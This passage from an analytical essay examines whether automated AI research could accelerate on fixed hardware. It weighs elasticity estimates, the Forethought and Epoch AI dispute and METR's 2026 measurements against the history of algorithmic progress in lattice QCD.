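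The table shows how much F grows when labour increases and computing does not, with equal weights for the two inputs.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | none |

The rows differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times the labour. It is therefore hard to tell from the early stages of an acceleration where it will end.

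A high ceiling is not enough for growth to keep accelerating, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth on fixed hardware requires

- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ equals 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1

Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. The left-hand sides are then 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so growth explodes only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

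### The dispute over computing

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that automating AI research could lead to a "software intelligence explosion". Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They also estimated that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its physical limits.

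Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the opposing case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that researchers need experimental data as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips. Among the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that software progress depends on experiments. Using a σ of 0.7, borrowed from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, they say a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that the evidence is poor, but treat such an acceleration as unlikely by default. If they are right, AI research is compute-bound, as lattice QCD is.

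Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A σ of about 0.7 implies that unlimited superhuman researchers could make AI software improve only five or six times faster than today. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failures early, savings that have no equivalent in a factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. Davidson prefers a σ of roughly 0.83 to 1, which would let a software-only acceleration run for some time before compute limited it.

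The two sides also disagree about what is scarce. Davidson points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. According to Forethought, this decline would have slowed progress if those experiments were the bottleneck.

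Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell steeply relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more computing per employee. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. They then counted frontier experiments instead. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than pay, because the largest models kept growing, yet pay's share of spending still fell, which gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

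The same 27 observations thus support opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

### Gains that depend on scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a different difficulty in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM network grew with the amount of computation used in training. Epoch AI, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total gain from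 LSTMs to modern Transformers is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data.

If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as companies bought more hardware. On fixed hardware, that source of progress would disappear. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test better training data, which Epoch AI considers another major source of progress. Better data might keep improving models without more chips.

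The two sides disagree less in their numerical forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency gains alone would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Epoch AI's 2026 article predicts strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of software progress of that size.

### Measured acceleration in 2026

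AI companies have begun to publish evidence from their own research. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, describes the growing role of the company's model Claude. The Next Web reported that Claude writes 80 per cent of the code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), while The Decoder put the share at over 90 per cent. People still review that code, and their review has become a bottleneck, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

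Code output can grow faster than research output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, disagreed with the calculation's assumptions. In August Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

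METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

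METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In an earlier note for METR (2026), two of its researchers listed possible limits on data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. But a doubling cannot settle the dispute over σ, because in the table above ten times the labour roughly doubles research effort even when the ceiling is only 5.

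Hardware was not fixed during this period either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. AI labour also uses computing, so in a software-only loop, chips that are running AI researchers are unavailable for experiments. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

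### Lattice QCD on the machines of 2001

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between lattice QCD and software-only AI research, so the one in this section is only an inference from the history of one field.

If computers had stopped improving in 2001 but physicists had still found the later algorithms, the 2001 and 2006 formulas for the amount of computation required show what they could have calculated. The table gives the time needed for 1,000 configurations with two dynamical quarks, assuming one group has the whole machine to itself. The 2001 machine is CP-PACS, which sustained 0.2 teraflops on such work. The 2008 machine sustains 100 teraflops, about the speed at which BMW's calculation of the light-hadron masses ran.

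| Pion mass, spacing, box width | 2001 machine, 2001 algorithms | 2001 machine, new algorithms | 2008 machine, 2001 algorithms | 2008 machine, new algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MeV, 0.1 fm, 3 fm | 8 years | 1 year | 6 days | 18 hours |
| 300 MeV, 0.1 fm, 3 fm | 170 years | 3 years | 4 months | 2 days |
| 300 MeV, 0.05 fm, 3 fm | 22,000 years | 190 years | 44 years | 5 months |
| 200 MeV, 0.065 fm, 4 fm | 170,000 years | 370 years | 330 years | 9 months |
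| 140 MeV, 0.1 fm, 5.6 fm | 370,000 years | 310 years | 750 years | 7 months |

New algorithms alone would have made simulations with 300 MeV pions feasible on a coarse grid. That would have been a real advance, because simulations with Wilson's quarks had been limited to much heavier masses. But a continuum limit also needs finer grids, where the new algorithms helped much less, and the calculation in the third row takes 190 years.

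The fourth row is close to what the 2008 spectrum calculation required. The run would have taken 370 years with the new algorithms on the old machine, and 330 years with the old algorithms on the new machine. With the new algorithms on the new machine, it takes nine months. Each improvement made the run about 500 times faster, and neither could have replaced the other.

These figures are rough because both formulas are extrapolations at the lightest masses. They also don't account for whether a large grid would fit in the older machine's memory, or for deflation, which sped up Dirac solves more than tenfold in the best case. Pooling CP-PACS with the American and Italian lattice machines of the time might have given 1.5 teraflops. With both deflation and the pooled machines, the ensembles in the last two rows would take four or five years each. A determined worldwide effort could then have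 produced one such ensemble, but hardly the several spacings and volumes that a reliable result requires.

In the cost formulas, gains from algorithms and hardware multiply, so a tenfold more efficient algorithm helps as much as a tenfold faster machine. The runs on Titan and Summit showed that this is only approximate, because the two gains partly overlapped. Even if the gains multiplied exactly, the formulas would describe only what physicists can do with algorithms they already have, while the dispute over σ is about how quickly researchers can find new ones.

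### Finding algorithms without large machines

The lattice record gives Davidson some support on that point. Many of the decisive ideas did not depend on the largest computers. The scheme for using several time steps, for example, was published years before groups combined it with mass splitting. Physicists could also test new algorithms and solvers on small grids. If more people had worked on algorithms, some of these advances would probably have come years earlier on the same machines.

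Small tests can also understate a method's value. Mass splitting gave only about a twofold gain in early tests, as did multigrid with heavy quarks on coarse grids, but both became far more valuable in harder calculations. A group without large machines might have dropped them too early.

Other problems appear only at scale. Physicists working only on coarse grids could have missed topological freezing and would have had little reason to develop open boundaries or tempering.

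AI researchers describe the same risk. According to Epoch AI's 2026 article, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Another reason AI experiments may need to be larger than lattice tests is that lattice physicists can often predict from theory how much more computation an algorithm will need as the grid grows, while AI researchers mostly have to train larger models to find out how a method scales.

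### How far the comparison holds

The lattice record suggests that better software on fixed hardware can bring a large burst of progress, which then slows as the remaining obstacles become ones that software cannot remove. Applying this to AI requires several premises, some of which are doubtful.

Better algorithms help both lattice QCD and language models more as the problems get harder. In lattice QCD, the compute saving implied by the two formulas rises steeply as the quarks get lighter. In language models, the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute. A few changes account for most of the gain in both fields because they altered how the required compute grows with difficulty. This part of the comparison holds well, though the largest gains in both fields are extrapolations. It implies that researchers with fixed hardware would miss much of the benefit of their best ideas, because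 they could not run the calculations those ideas help most.

The slowdown in lattice QCD's algorithmic progress is harder to apply to AI research. Between 2001 and 2006, algorithms reduced the work for light quarks by the equivalent of two- to fourfold a year. The later comparison on Titan found a further gain of four- to eightfold, on machines and programs more than a decade newer. Ideas seem to have become harder to find, partly because physicists can remove each power of the quark mass from the scaling of the computing work only once. But lattice physicists are solving a fixed equation, and every algorithm must give the same answer. AI research has no such fixed target, so if one approach stops improving, researchers can switch to different training data, a different type of model or a different way of using it. Davidson makes this point when arguing that it is enough for one of many routes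 to better AI to avoid the computing bottleneck. Lattice physicists also escaped some limits by changing the question, as ALPHA did with the strong coupling, but they had fewer alternatives because the equation was fixed.

A fixed equation also makes checking easier. The accept-or-reject test in hybrid Monte Carlo keeps the averages correct even when a new method works badly, so physicists can compare algorithms solely by how much computing they need. An AI researcher who changes a training method must also check whether the new model is better, which benchmarks measure imperfectly. AI research should therefore need more computing to test each idea, which supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. This difference may matter less for tasks with clear right answers, where METR found most of its evidence of acceleration.

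The premise about labour is the weakest, because lattice QCD has never had an abundance of researchers, while the computing available to one group grew by a factor of at least 140,000 between 1989 and 2026. The ratio of labour to computing therefore fell, whereas in a software-only loop it would rise. Because the record covers only a few people using ever more computing, it cannot show what a million researchers would do with a fixed amount, and it cannot be used to estimate σ for AI.

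Lattice QCD also has no feedback loop. A better algorithm yields more accurate particle masses, but these don't help anyone write the next algorithm. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this difference with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Progress can be rapid even below 1, as it was in lattice QCD. AI could differ because better models can do more of the research.

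AI training has no known equivalent of the sign problem, which makes computing time grow exponentially. This is a reason to expect fewer hard limits in AI than in lattice QCD. But physicists could identify the sign problem because they knew the equation and could calculate how the cancellations grow. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities a given amount of computing can produce, so such a limit could exist without anyone having recognised it.
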